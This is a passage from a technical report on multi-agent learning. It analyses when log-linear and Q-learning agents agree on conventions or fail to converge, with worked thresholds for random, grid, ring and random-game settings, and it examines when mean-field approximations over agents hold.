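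| Contact network | Degree | Mean-field threshold | Exact threshold | m at T = 1 | m at T = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random network | 4 | 2 | 1.44 | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| Square grid | 4 | 2 | 1.13 | 0.91 | 0 |
| Ring | 2 | 1 | none above 0 | 0 | 0 |

At T = 1.3, identical agents agree on the random network, where 83% choose the majority action, but not on the grid. The mean-field model predicts 94% for both.

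The threshold for the random network comes from following one agent's influence outwards. Fix one agent on A. Its neighbour's agreement level rises from 0 to tanh(J/T), which is about 0.37 at T = 1.3. That neighbour passes the influence on to its k − 1 other neighbours, and so on. At each step the influence on a single agent shrinks by the factor tanh(J/T), while the number of agents it reaches grows by the factor k − 1. Agreement can spread through the whole population if the product is greater than 1, so the threshold, as *Critical phenomena in complex networks* (2007) states it, is where

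(k − 1) tanh(J/T) = 1, or T = 2J/ln[k/(k − 2)]

For k = 4 and J = 1/2, the threshold is T = 1/ln 2, or 1.44. The product is 1.10 at T = 1.3 and 0.96 at T = 1.5. The argument assumes that influence never returns to an agent through a loop. Large random networks contain loops, but few short ones. *Why Loops Don't Matter* shows that, for random networks of degree 3, the threshold and the agreement level are the same as on a network with no loops.

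A grid has many short loops, so different routes often lead to the same agents. An agent on the grid has 20 others exactly five steps away, compared with 324 on the loop-free network, so influence reaches fewer new agents as it spreads. Lars Onsager's 1944 solution of the square-grid Ising model puts the threshold at 1/ln(1 + √2), or 1.13. *Critical properties of the Ising model in hyperbolic space* (2019) compares several regular lattices with loop-free networks of the same degree and finds that the square grid behaves least like its loop-free counterpart near the threshold.

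On a ring, k − 1 is 1, so the number of agents that influence reaches at each step does not grow, while the influence itself weakens. The formula gives a threshold of 0. Ernst Ising found the same result for a line of atoms in his 1924 thesis.

Only part of the gap between 2 and 1.44 comes from keeping the same neighbours. If the revising agent looked at four agents drawn afresh from a large population each time, the threshold would be about 1.55, because softmax responds less strongly, on average, to a small sample than to the true average. Keeping the same four neighbours lowers the threshold to 1.44, because a neighbour's action partly reflects the agent's own earlier choices and so gives less information about the population. Arranging the neighbours in a grid lowers it to 1.13.

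The mean-field prediction improves with more neighbours. On a random network of degree 10, the exact threshold is 4.48 and the mean-field prediction is 5. At degree 30, they are 14.5 and 15.

### How clusters block one another

The ring is the clearest example of how agreement fails. At T = 0.5, half the mean-field threshold for two neighbours, the mean-field equation predicts an agreement level of 0.96. On the actual ring, neighbours match 88% of the time, but the mismatches at the other 12% of links divide the ring into alternating runs of A and B, each about eight agents long, which cancel out. Lowering the temperature to 0.2 lengthens the runs to about 150 agents. At that temperature, a ring of 50 agents would usually agree for a while, but a ring of 10,000 would not.

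A cluster survives when few links cross its edge. Consider a connected block of 100 agents on B in a population that otherwise chooses A. On a ring, 2 links cross the edge of the block, however long it is. On a grid, 40 links cross the edge of a square block. On a random network of degree 4, about 200 links cross, because the 100 agents have 400 link ends and only about 200 of these are needed to connect the block, leaving the rest to lead outside it.

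An agent on the straight edge of a grid block has three neighbours on its own side and one on the other. At T = 1.3 it makes the same choice as its own side 82% of the time, and so does the agent facing it across the edge. Neither cluster easily spreads into the other, while random choices keep creating new clusters inside the old ones. On the random network, the average member of a block has two neighbours outside it. Almost no agent is sheltered from outside influence, so minority clusters dissolve.

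The average agreement level does not show how agents are arranged. It is 0 both when all agents toss coins and when half the population forms solid blocks of A and the other half solid blocks of B. The mean-field equation does not distinguish between these populations. It assumes that each agent has an even mixture of A and B neighbours, which is true of hardly any agent inside a block.

Average reward is also a poor guide to whether a population has a common convention. At T = 1.3, Onsager's solution implies that neighbours on the grid match about 76% of the time, so an agent earns about 3.0 of a possible 4. On the random network, neighbours match about 79% of the time and an agent earns about 3.2. The random network has a common convention and the grid has none, yet their average rewards differ by only about 5%. Whether the lack of a convention is a serious failure depends on the task.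 It matters little if agents only ever deal with their neighbours, but it is a serious failure if the whole population needs one convention.

The clusters that keep a grid from agreeing on one of two equal options can also protect a much better option until it spreads. *The Statistical Mechanics of Best-Response Strategy Revision* (Blume, 1993) studies agents on a grid who always choose the best reply to their four neighbours, with no randomness except in the order of revision. Suppose that a mismatch has a payoff of zero and a match on A has more than three times the payoff of a match on B. An agent then prefers A if even one neighbour has chosen it. Two adjacent agents on A will therefore never leave it, their neighbours will join them, and A will spread over the whole grid. In a large well-mixed population, the same two agents would barely change the average, and both would go back to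 B.

### What additional links do

*Learning to Coordinate over Networks with Bounded Rationality* (Wang, Akyol and Vasconcelos, 2026) proves several results about which links a designer should add to a network of log-linear learners. In its game, each agent decides whether to attempt a joint task of difficulty θ. An agent that attempts the task earns 1 − θ for each neighbour that also attempts it and −θ for each neighbour that does not. An agent that stays out earns 0. At θ = 1/2, the game is equivalent to the matching game with all payoffs halved. Below 1/2, the best outcome is for everyone to attempt the task, and above 1/2, log-linear learning favours everyone staying out.

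Their measure is the long-run probability that every agent takes the favoured action. They prove that this probability rises as the temperature falls and whenever the designer adds a link, whichever two agents it joins. For a new link, the proof is that the arrangement in which all agents agree gains the most weight possible, while every arrangement with a mismatch on that link gains less, so the agreed arrangement's share of the total weight rises.

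For networks with equal degrees k, Wang, Akyol and Vasconcelos also give a temperature that is certainly low enough. With N agents, the probability that all of them take the favoured action is at least

[1 / (1 + exp(−k|1/2 − θ|/T))]ᴺ

With 14 agents and θ = 0.3, a temperature of 0.16 is low enough to guarantee a 90% chance of full coordination if each agent has four neighbours, and 0.33 is low enough if each has eight. Doubling the number of neighbours doubles the temperature at which the bound guarantees this chance. The paper concludes that the rationality (1/T) that agents need is inversely proportional to their degree, but the proof establishes this only for the upper bound. At θ = 1/2, as in the matching game, the bound gives no guarantee.

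For a fixed number of links, spreading them evenly is best when the temperature is very high, and the paper uses an approximation to extend this result to very large populations. Between these cases, equal degrees maximise a lower bound on the probability, but whether they are always optimal remains open. In a numerical comparison of networks with 14 agents and 42 links, the network in which every agent had six neighbours did better than the randomly generated irregular ones.

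The claim that only the degrees matter in large populations needs caution, because it treats M, or its counterpart in this game, as normally distributed across all possible arrangements of actions. This works well for typical arrangements, in which agents seem to choose by coin toss. At a fixed temperature, however, the probabilities in a large population depend on rare arrangements with many matches, where the normal approximation can fail. The random network loses agreement at a temperature of 1.44 and the grid at 1.13, although they have equal degrees and the same number of links.

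Full coordination is also a much stricter standard than a high agreement level. On the random network at T = 1, about 3.6% of agents choose the minority action at any moment. In a population of 1,000, the chance that all of them match is practically zero, even though the convention is secure. The theorems therefore show which changes help, but not where the threshold is.

Much of the benefit of more links comes from adding up payoffs, which acts like lowering the temperature. If agents average their payoffs instead, the mean-field threshold of the matching game is 1/2 for any degree. On random networks, the exact threshold then rises only from 0.36 with four neighbours to 0.45 with ten, and it can never exceed 0.5. In a system that averages rewards, extra links will help little once agents have about ten neighbours.

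### From log-linear learners to Q-learners

All of these exact thresholds hold for agents that react to their neighbours' latest actions. A Q-learner with a small learning rate responds to something closer to the average of its neighbours' behaviour over many rounds. Blume and Durlauf analyse agents that respond to such averages. Each agent i then has its own agreement level, mᵢ, the average of its choices when A counts as 1 and B as −1, and with summed payoffs

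mᵢ = tanh((sum of the neighbours' levels)/2T)

If all agents behave alike, this reduces to the mean-field equation on any network with equal degrees. The threshold is then 2 on the random network and on the grid, and even agents on the ring can agree below T = 1. But agents can also behave differently from one another, as in Blume and Durlauf's example of five agents in a line who average over their neighbours. At a low enough temperature, this system has a fixed point in which the two agents on the left nearly always choose B, the two on the right nearly always choose A, and the middle one chooses at random. A long memory smooths out chance variation in single rounds, but it can leave such clusters in place.

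A population of Q-learners on a grid will therefore probably lose agreement at a temperature between 1.13 and 2, depending on the learning rate and how the population starts. These results are for simple learners, not deep networks. A shared policy, for example, gives identical values for identical inputs, which could break up the clusters or produce one convention everywhere. A firmer prediction for deep learners is that, with the degree held at four, agreement should fail at a lower temperature on the grid than on the random network.

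## Calculating when learning never settles

In the matching game, a population always settles under the Q-learning dynamics, even if its agents fail to agree. When agents' interests conflict, the population may never settle. If one agent gains by matching and its neighbour gains by differing, every adjustment by one gives the other a reason to adjust. Their choice probabilities can then cycle regularly or become chaotic. In the chaotic case, they never repeat, and a tiny difference at the start soon leads to quite different behaviour.

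### Random games with many players

In *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (2011), Galla and Farmer asked how common such behaviour is. They drew all the payoffs of two players at random from a normal distribution and kept them fixed while the players learned. After each round, a player multiplies its score for every action by 1 − α and adds the payoff the action would have earned. It then chooses by softmax from the scores multiplied by β. A Q-learner adds only α times the payoff, so the scores here are larger by a factor of 1/α, and the ratio α/β takes the place of the temperature T. Players with a long memory (a small α) act like Q-learners at a low temperature.

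Learning settled at a single fixed point at high temperatures and with strongly opposed payoffs for the two players. At low temperatures, it cycled or became chaotic if the payoffs were less strongly opposed. If the payoffs tended to rise and fall together, learning settled at one of many fixed points.

Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended the model to any number of players, p. A parameter Γ sets how the players' payoffs are related. At −1 they always sum to zero, at 0 they are unrelated, and at p − 1 all players always receive the same. Simulation alone could not answer the question, because the payoff tables for ten players with ten actions each contain a hundred billion numbers. They turned to the generating functional, a tool from the physics of disordered materials, which works as follows:

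1. Let the number of actions become very large and average over all possible payoff tables. All actions are then statistically alike, so one equation describes the probability of a typical action.
2. In that equation, random noise stands in for the payoffs that depend on the other players. The strength of the noise has to match the spread of probabilities that the equation itself produces.
3. Assume that learning has come to rest, and solve for this spread.
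4. Add a small disturbance and calculate whether it dies out.

This too is a mean-field method, but it averages over games and actions, whereas the population equation averages over agents.

With unrelated payoffs, the last step is short enough to follow by hand. Suppose that every player's probabilities shift slightly. Each of the p − 1 others then changes the payoffs that a given player can expect. Because the payoffs are random, these changes partly cancel, and their total grows only as √(p − 1). Softmax converts a change in payoffs into a change in probabilities that is proportional to 1/T. Unequal action probabilities strengthen the effect, by a factor that reaches √e at the boundary, where e is 2.718. The disturbance dies out if

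T > √(e(p − 1))

The boundary is 1.6 for two players, 4.9 for ten and 16 for a hundred. For opposed payoffs, with Γ between −1 and 0, the unstable region grows at the same rate, so at any given temperature learning stops settling once there are enough players. In zero-sum games with two players, learning settles at any positive temperature, but with three or more it fails to settle over a range of low temperatures.

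Sanders and colleagues checked the boundary with simulations from 500 starting points per setting. The boundary was quite accurate for two players with 50 actions. For five players, who could have only four actions each, learning settled at somewhat lower temperatures than predicted. The calculation does not distinguish cycles from chaos, but the simulations mostly showed chaos. In one three-player game, the probability of a single action varied by a factor of up to 10²⁰.

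The calculation fails for positive Γ, where players share goals. In that range, the simulations showed a growing number of stable fixed points instead of chaos. Adding players to a cooperative task would then mainly add conventions that the group can get stuck on.

The other limit is the scale of the payoffs. Sanders and colleagues scale them so that, when everyone plays at random, the expected payoffs of a player's actions typically differ by about 1. More players means more combinations to average over, so individual payoffs must grow to keep that difference constant. With 20 actions, the standard deviation of individual payoffs is 4.5 in a two-player game and 20 in a three-player game. If that standard deviation stayed at 1, the boundary would fall from 0.37 to 0.12 when a third player joined, so adding players makes learning less stable only if the payoffs grow too.

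### What changes on a contact network

These games also assume that every player's payoff depends on everyone else's action. Hussain and Belardinelli (2024), in *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning in Competitive Networks*, dropped that assumption. Each of their agents plays a separate two-player random game with each of its k neighbours and adds up the payoffs. They followed the same four steps, and the total number of agents disappeared from the stability condition. Only k remained. For unrelated payoffs the condition works out at

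T > √(ek)

In a full network, every agent is linked to every other, so k is one less than the number of agents and the formula is the same as before. The boundary is 11.5 with 50 agents and 52 with 1,000. On a ring, k is 2, so the boundary is 2.3 for any number of agents. The earlier problem of scale does not arise, because each game has only two players and its payoffs need not grow with the population.

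Simulations by Hussain and Belardinelli supported this difference. When 50 agents played a version of rock-paper-scissors, a temperature of about 0.3 was enough for learning to settle on the ring, but the full network needed a much higher one. Across 250 random games, the temperature at which all of them settled did not change as the ring grew, but it rose with the size of the full network. In a related set of runs, the measured boundary between settling and not settling was above the theoretical one, which they attributed to slow learning that had not settled after 75,000 steps.

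### A temperature that guarantees convergence

The random games show what is typical, but a designer wants a guarantee for one particular game. *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning* (Hussain, Leonte and colleagues, 2023) proves one for the Q-learning dynamics. The proof uses the fact that a quantal response equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium of a modified game, in which each agent earns a bonus of T times the randomness (entropy) of its choices. The bonus gives each agent's payoff a curvature of at least T, which pulls the agent back when it strays. The game's own payoffs can push agents further in the direction they have already moved. If the pull is stronger than the largest possible combined push, there is only one equilibrium, and learning reaches it from any starting point.

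The size of the push depends on the game and on the contact network. The game affects it through the intensity of identical interests, which is the largest factor by which the matrix A + Bᵀ can stretch a vector. Here A and B are the payoff matrices of the two agents on a link, and Bᵀ is B with rows and columns exchanged. The intensity is 0 if one agent's gain is always the other's loss, and 2 in the matching game with a payoff of 1 per match.

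For the network, Hussain and colleagues at first used the largest degree. Their simulations suggested that this was too cautious. In a star, where one hub is linked to all the other agents, the hub has as many neighbours as any agent in a full network of the same size, yet the temperature needed for convergence rose more slowly as agents were added. They conjectured that a different measure would give a tighter bound, and *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* contains the proof. If every link carries the same game, learning converges to a unique equilibrium when

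T > ½ × (intensity of identical interests) × (spectral radius)

The spectral radius is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix, which has a 1 for each linked pair of agents and a 0 for every other pair. It gives the rate at which a disturbance would grow if every agent passed it on in full to all its neighbours. On a ring it is 2, and in a fully connected network of N agents it is N − 1. In a star with 100 outer agents it is 10, although the hub has 100 neighbours.

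Leonte, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence and Connectivity*, prove a version without the factor of ½. Their proof bounds the two directions of every link separately and adds the results, which makes the condition twice as strict as necessary. Their main contribution concerns random networks, in which each pair of agents has a link with probability p. With probability at least 1 − ε, the spectral radius of such a network is at most

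(N − 1)p + √(2(N − 1)p(1 − p) ln(2N/ε)) + ⅔ ln(2N/ε)

The leading term, (N − 1)p, is the expected degree. The other terms account for the chance that some part of the network is unusually dense, and they are large in sparse networks. With 150 agents, p = 0.05 and ε = 0.05, the expected degree is 7.5 but the bound is 24. If the population grows to 15,000 while the expected degree stays at 7.5, the bound rises only to 30, because the number of agents then affects the bound only through a logarithm.

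Their Theorem 1 states that learning converges if T exceeds this bound. The bound omits, without explanation, the intensity of identical interests, which multiplies the spectral radius in the lemma behind the theorem. As stated, the theorem cannot hold for every game. Multiplying all payoffs and the temperature by ten leaves the agents' paths unchanged, so any valid threshold has to grow with the payoffs. The theorem follows from the lemma if the intensity is at most 1, and from the sharper condition with the factor of ½ if it is at most 2. Leonte and colleagues simulate two games with identical payoffs on every link, and the theorem holds for both because their intensities are 0.2 and 2. For larger payoffs, the safe course is to multiply the bound by half the intensity.

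### Simulations on random networks, and the size of the steps

One of the two games is the Network Sato game, a rock-paper-scissors in which a tie pays 0.5 to one agent on the link and −0.3 to the other. Leonte and colleagues ran Q-learning for 4,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1 and looked for the lowest temperature at which all 50 runs settled. When the link probability was 0.05, a temperature below 2 was enough even for more than 150 agents, but when it was 0.75, learning could fail to settle with as few as 25. Each agent has about 7.5 neighbours in the larger population and 18 in the smaller one, so the number of neighbours, not the number of agents, predicts whether learning settles. The same trend appeared in a game that the theorems do not cover, where payoffs differ from link to link.

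In networks made of communities, agents in sparsely linked communities settled at lower temperatures than those in dense ones. A designer could therefore set a separate temperature for each community and limit the extra randomness to the dense ones.

The smooth equation accounts for only part of these results. In rock-paper-scissors, a small disturbance mostly circles around the equal mixture of the three actions. A linear calculation near that mixture shows that the disturbance spirals inwards in the smooth equation when T is above about one thirtieth of the spectral radius, which is about 0.6 for the network of 25 agents. The actual algorithm takes separate steps, and a straight step along a curved path ends slightly too far out. For these steps, with a learning rate of 0.1, the same calculation gives a boundary of about 0.15 times the spectral radius, or 2.7 for the 25 agents and 1.3 for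 the 150. Both figures fit the simulations. With a learning rate of 0.01, the boundary for the 25 agents should fall to about 1.1.

Step size can therefore decide whether learning settles, even though the learning rate only changes the speed of the smooth equation. The guarantee that zero-sum games on a network settle at any positive temperature also applies to the smooth equation, and it can fail for a real learner that takes large steps. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* gives an example with two groups of equal size, one of which learns three times as fast as the other. The population reaches a fixed point at low learning rates but becomes unstable or chaotic when both rates rise together. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) reports possible chaos with two players and two actions. Any chaos there would depend on the discrete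 steps, because a smooth equation for two probabilities cannot be chaotic.

### Convergence is not coordination

Both guarantees are sufficient but not necessary, and the matching game with four neighbours shows how conservative they are. The intensity is 2 and the spectral radius is 4, so the condition of Leonte and colleagues requires a temperature above 8, and the sharper one a temperature above 4. The mean-field calculation found a unique equilibrium at temperatures of 2 and above. The factor of two between the sharper condition and this result comes from the entropy bonus. With two actions, raising one probability lowers the other, so the bonus pulls agents back at least twice as strongly as the proof assumes.

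The greater problem is that the guaranteed outcome is itself a coordination failure. The even split is always an equilibrium of the matching game, so a unique equilibrium must be the even split, with every agent choosing at random. A designer who raised the temperature above 8 to guarantee convergence would therefore also guarantee that no agreement emerges. No theorem of this kind applies below 2, where the population can agree.

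The conclusion is weaker but still holds when payoffs are unequal. In the earlier example, where a match on A has a payoff of 1.2 instead of 1, the equilibrium is already unique at T = 1.7, with about 92% of agents choosing A. The sharper condition requires a temperature above 4.8, where only 54% choose A.

Distance from a Nash equilibrium does not reveal the failure either. *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* gives a formula for how much an agent at a quantal response equilibrium could gain if it alone changed its choice. It also gives a central procedure that uses this formula to choose temperatures that reduce the gain while keeping learning stable. At the even split in the matching game, the gain is zero because both actions earn the same. Yet each agent matches only two of its four neighbours on average and earns half of what it would if all agents agreed.

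These guarantees are useful in games such as rock-paper-scissors, where the main danger is that agents never stop adjusting and a mixed outcome is acceptable. In a coordination game, the smooth dynamics settle without them, and obtaining them means giving up the agreement that the designer wanted.

### Adding up payoffs or averaging them

All the network results above assume that an agent adds up the payoffs from its neighbours. Suppose that it averages them instead. On a network where every agent has k neighbours, each link's payoffs are then divided by k, and so is the intensity of identical interests. The spectral radius is k. The two cancel, and the sharper condition becomes

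T > ½ × (intensity for undivided payoffs)

The guarantee no longer depends on degree, so it is the same for a ring and a fully connected network of a thousand agents. For the matching game, it holds when the temperature is above 1.

Averaging has a larger effect in random games. The sum of k unrelated payoffs grows as √k, so their average shrinks as 1/√k, and the boundary for unrelated payoffs becomes √(e/k). It falls from 1.2 on a ring to 0.24 in a full network of 50 agents. Under averaging, extra neighbours make learning more stable because their random influences cancel.

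The finding that dense networks prevent learning from settling therefore depends partly on how rewards scale with the number of neighbours. It applies to a robot that collects a separate reward from each encounter, but not to a training program that divides the total reward by the number of neighbours. Many programs normalise rewards in this or a similar way, so an analyst should check the reward function before attributing the failure to settle to the contact network.

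### Delayed responses

Large steps cause overshooting because agents keep moving after the situation has changed. A delay in what they respond to, or in what responds to them, has a similar effect. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, studies a population in which agents gain from "radical" behaviour, while an institution punishes it on the basis of old observations. If x is the share of radical agents, then

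dx/dt = x(1 − x) · [a − C · F(x(t − Δ))]

where a is the advantage of radical behaviour, C is the cost of punishment, and F is the probability of punishment, which rises with the share of radicals observed Δ time units ago. At the equilibrium x*, expected punishment cancels the advantage. Without delay this equilibrium is stable, since any excess of radicals brings more punishment.

Close to the equilibrium, a deviation u follows du/dt = −b u(t − Δ), where b is C · x*(1 − x*) times the slope of F. It dies out only if the delay is shorter than

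Δ = π/(2b)

At this critical delay, the correction responds to the state a quarter of a cycle earlier. It therefore still pushes downwards when the deviation has reached zero, and the deviation becomes negative. The resulting oscillation has a period of four times the delay. In Itkin's numerical example, the equilibrium share is about 63% and the critical delay is 0.47 time units. Itkin also proves that the oscillation starts small and grows gradually as the delay increases past the critical value, so the system does not diverge.

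The minus sign in front of b is essential. In the matching game, delayed information about a majority still pushes agents towards it, so adding a delay to the mean-field equation slows the approach to agreement but does not change the threshold temperature. Delay is dangerous in tasks where agents should avoid what others are doing, such as choosing the less crowded road, and in systems where a controller pushes back.

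To test whether the effect holds in a less tidy setting, Itkin simulated 240 agents in six communities, with 50 runs of 500 steps for each condition. Fixed agents drew their actions from an unchanging distribution. Reactive agents had no memory and applied a simple threshold rule to the latest available alarm signal. A third kind of agent used Q-learning with a table of 36 situations. Itkin counts a run as a "runaway" if the share of radicals exceeds 40% at some point in its second half. The name is misleading because the average share in these runs never exceeded 30%, and the simulations show large but bounded swings.

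| Delay (steps) | Fixed | Reactive | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 4 | 0% | 80% | 18% |
| 8 | 0% | 96% | 32% |
| 14 | 0% | 96% | 50% |
| 20 | 0% | 96% | 66% |

For reactive agents, the change is abrupt. With a delay of two steps, 90% of runs were stable, but with three steps, 62% were runaways. The percentages depend on the 40% limit. At a limit of 50%, the figure for reactive agents at the longest delay drops to 64%. However, the order of the three kinds of agent stayed the same for limits from 30% to 50% and on a denser network.

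Itkin concludes that reacting to stale signals causes the instability and that learning dampens it, because Q-values preserve a memory of past punishment. The first claim is well supported. Reactive agents were stable without delay and fixed agents were stable with it, so the swings need both a delay and agents that respond to the delayed signal. The second claim is less certain because the Q-learners differed from the reactive agents not only in having memory but also in acting at random 8% of the time. Even without delay, only about 42% of the Q-learners' runs were stable, compared with all of the reactive agents' runs. A fairer test would add memory to the reactive rule and change nothing else.

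The formula for the critical delay also contains the slope of F, so the critical delay is shorter for an institution that switches abruptly from tolerance to punishment than for one that responds gradually. With Q-learners and a delay of 15 steps, the share of runaways rose from 16% for the most gradual response to 64% for the sharpest.

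## Checking that averaging over agents is allowed

A mean-field threshold is reliable only to the extent that averaging over agents is justified, which depends on three conditions. The population must be large, so that chance differences between agents cancel. An agent's neighbours must choose independently of one another and of the agent itself. The agents must also be interchangeable, so that swapping any two would change nothing for the rest. *Learning, Misspecification, and Cognitive Arbitrage in Linear-Quadratic Network Games* (Zhu and Han, 2026) obtains a mean-field limit for a network game if neighbourhoods grow without bound, the influence of each link shrinks as 1/n (with n agents), every agent feels the same total influence, and actions become exchangeable. No real population satisfies these conditions exactly, so an analyst has to look for signs that the averaging fails.

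| Condition | Sign that it has failed | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Large population | The measured agreement level depends on the number of agents | Repeat with four times as many agents |
| Independent neighbours | Neighbours match more often than the agreement level implies | Reshuffle the links before every interaction |
| Interchangeable agents | The group's outcome follows the choices of a few agents | Replace single agents, starting with the best connected |

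### Population size

If N agents each toss a coin to choose between A and B, the agreement level typically differs from 0 by about 1/√N, which is 0.1 for 100 agents and 0.01 for 10,000. *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same rate for population averages in general, so quadrupling the number of agents halves the error.

Agents that respond to one another amplify these fluctuations. For 1,000 log-linear learners who all interact with one another, with payoffs scaled so that the threshold temperature is 2, the mean-field equation predicts an agreement level of 0 at any temperature from 2 upwards. In the exact long-run distribution, the typical size of the agreement level is 0.045 at T = 4, 0.13 at T = 2.1 and 0.19 at the threshold, compared with 0.03 for coin tossers. Close to the threshold, an agreement level of 0.15 could therefore be either a weak convention or chance.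 A larger population would make the two easier to tell apart, but fluctuations at the threshold shrink only as N^(-1/4). Four times as many agents reduce them by about 30%, compared with 50% if the agents were independent.

The square-root rule also assumes that the agents' deviations are independent. If every pair of agents has a correlation of only 0.01, the average over 1,000 agents fluctuates as much as the average over 91 independent ones, and adding more agents barely reduces the fluctuation. Agents that share a policy can be correlated because one unlucky training batch shifts all their values at once. *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* treats such shocks as "common noise", which makes the mean field random. To measure this randomness, an experimenter has to repeat the whole training run from different random starting weights.

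### How small errors grow with time

A population that is large enough to average over in a short task can be far too small in a long one. Yardim, Goldman and He (2024), in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, study games in which agents move between states for H steps and earn a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Both the moves and the rewards can depend on how the population is distributed. They take the equilibrium policy for infinitely many agents, give it to each of N agents, and ask how much a single agent could gain by deviating. If the gain is small, the mean-field solution is a good approximation to an equilibrium of the N-agent game.

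Whether averaging over agents is justified depends on L, the largest factor by which one step can magnify the difference between two population distributions. If L is 1, the possible gain is at most of order H³/√N for H steps and N agents. Doubling the number of steps then requires 64 times as many agents to keep the same bound, which is demanding but may still be feasible. If L is above 1, the bound grows as Lᴴ, and with L = 2 each additional step requires more than four times as many agents. Differences cannot grow in this way if an agent's next state depends only on its own current state and action, even if its rewards depend on the other agents.

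Yardim and colleagues show that this upper bound is not too pessimistic by constructing a game with six situations and two actions. Each agent starts on the left or the right with equal probability, and every two steps the agents choose sides again, with probabilities that exaggerate the current majority. An infinite population stays evenly split, and in its only equilibrium all agents choose their actions at random. A finite population usually starts slightly uneven. With a million agents, the gap between the two sides is typically about 0.001 of the population. It grows roughly fivefold every two steps, so it exceeds half the population after eight steps, and soon afterwards all agents are on the same side. The game's rewards make the equilibrium policy do badly when this happens. A single agent could gain an amount proportional to H by deviating unless N is at least of order 2ᴴ, which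 is about a million for 20 steps and a trillion for 40.

Games without a fixed end behave similarly, with the discount factor γ replacing the horizon. If differences between distributions never grow, the possible gain is at most of order 1/((1 − γ)³√N). If they can grow, the possible gain in some games shrinks no faster than N^(−log₂(1/γ)). At γ = 0.99, a population a thousand times larger would reduce that lower bound by only about 10%.

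These are worst cases, and they concern equilibria rather than learning, but the same mechanism appears in the matching game, where small majorities grow whenever the temperature is below the threshold. With four neighbours and T = 1.3, the mean-field equation multiplies a slight majority by 1.54 in each round. If m starts at exactly 0, it stays there, and the equation predicts that the agents never agree. If m starts at 0.03, a typical chance majority among 1,000 agents, it passes 0.5 after seven rounds. For a million agents the typical starting majority is 0.001, and m takes about fifteen rounds to pass 0.5. Making the population a thousand times larger therefore keeps the prediction from m = 0 accurate for about eight more rounds.

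An analyst should therefore solve the equation twice, starting once from a small majority for A and once from a small majority for B, and report both outcomes. The equation can show that a population will agree and roughly how strongly, but whether it agrees on A or B depends on chance.

### Fixed and reshuffled networks

In a fixed network, which physicists call "quenched", agents keep the same neighbours throughout. In a reshuffled or "annealed" network, each agent keeps the same number of links, but all links are redrawn at random before every interaction. *Langevin approach for the dynamics of the contact process* (2008) notes that mean-field predictions usually assume a reshuffled network. Reshuffling destroys any correlation that neighbours have built up by meeting repeatedly, so comparing the same agents on both networks isolates the effect of repeated meetings. *Network topology shapes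 consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) uses this comparison as a control for language models.

Reshuffling the links preserves only the number of neighbours each agent has, so it makes a square grid and a random network of degree 4 equivalent. For log-linear learners, the threshold on both becomes 1.55, the value calculated earlier for neighbours drawn afresh, compared with 1.13 on the fixed grid and 1.44 on the fixed random network. At T = 1.3, agents that could not agree on the fixed grid would agree once their links were reshuffled.

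If a prediction fails on the fixed network but holds on the reshuffled one, repeated meetings between the same agents caused the failure. If it fails on both, the likely causes are small neighbourhoods, differences between agents or a wrong equation for the learning rule.

Rewiring is not always possible in a system that is already running. An easier check is to measure the share of links that join agents making the same choice. If agents chose independently, with an agreement level of m, this share would be (1 + m²)/2. At T = 1.3, that would be 72% on the random network and 50% on the grid, but the actual shares, given earlier, are 79% and 76%. The much larger gap on the grid shows that agents making the same choice are clustered there.

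### Q-learners on four kinds of network

In September 2026, Wang and colleagues published the most direct recent test for Q-learners. They compared a mean-field equation with 100 simulation runs on each of four kinds of fixed network: random networks with equal degrees, random networks with unequal degrees, networks dominated by a few hubs, and geometric networks, in which agents link to others nearby. The agents had a learning rate of 0.4 and a temperature of 0.5, and they averaged the payoffs from their neighbours. The root-mean-square error in the share of cooperators over the whole course of learning was of the order of 0.01. It was largest with an average of four neighbours and smaller with 10 or 16. With four, the predicted curves followed the simulations closely on the first three kinds of network, but there was a visible gap on the geometric network.

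This is encouraging, but the game was an easy one for averaging. A shared resource, n, moved the payoffs between a prisoner's dilemma (n = 1) and a game in which cooperation always pays (n = 0). From the payoffs that Wang and colleagues list, the advantage of cooperating works out to (1 − 2n)(1 + x), where x is the share of an agent's neighbours that cooperate. Neighbours can therefore change the size of the advantage by up to a factor of two, but only the resource determines its sign. In the matching game, the neighbours alone determine which action is better, so an agent inside a cluster of B players learns the opposite of what the population average suggests. The feedback in the main comparison also tended to damp small errors, because more cooperation enriched the resource, which made cooperation less attractive.

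The results support averaging for Q-learners whose incentives come mostly from a common environment. They do not show that it works for conventions on a sparse network, and Wang and colleagues expect it to be less accurate in sparse networks with strong local correlations or communities.

As a rule of thumb, correlations between neighbours matter less when an agent's neighbours have many neighbours of their own. *Accuracy of Mean-Field Theory for Dynamics on Real-World Networks* (Gleeson, Melnik and colleagues, 2010) compared mean-field predictions with simulations on 21 real networks. The network's average degree was an unreliable guide to the theory's accuracy, and the average degree of an agent's neighbours was a better one. For a model of an epidemic, the theory was very accurate on a map of the internet with an average degree of only 4. A neighbour with many other contacts hardly responds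 to any one of them, so its state is only weakly related to the agent's. On artificial networks of agents with either 3 or 12 neighbours, the error was greatest when the agents with 3 were linked only to each other.

The rule is easy to apply, but it has two gaps. It gives 4 for both the square grid and the random network of degree 4, although averaging fails much worse on the grid. A star with 100 outer agents also passes, with a score of 99, because nearly every agent's only neighbour is the hub. The score reflects that the outer agents have almost no influence on the hub, but it does not account for the hub's large influence on them.

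### A few influential agents

In *An Overview of Some Extensions of Mean Field Games*, Laurière (2025) divides interchangeability into two parts. Homogeneity means that all agents follow the same rules and have the same rewards. Anonymity means that an agent responds only to how many others are doing what, not to which others are doing it. A population can violate one without violating the other. For example, anonymity fails in the star even if its agents are identical copies of one program.

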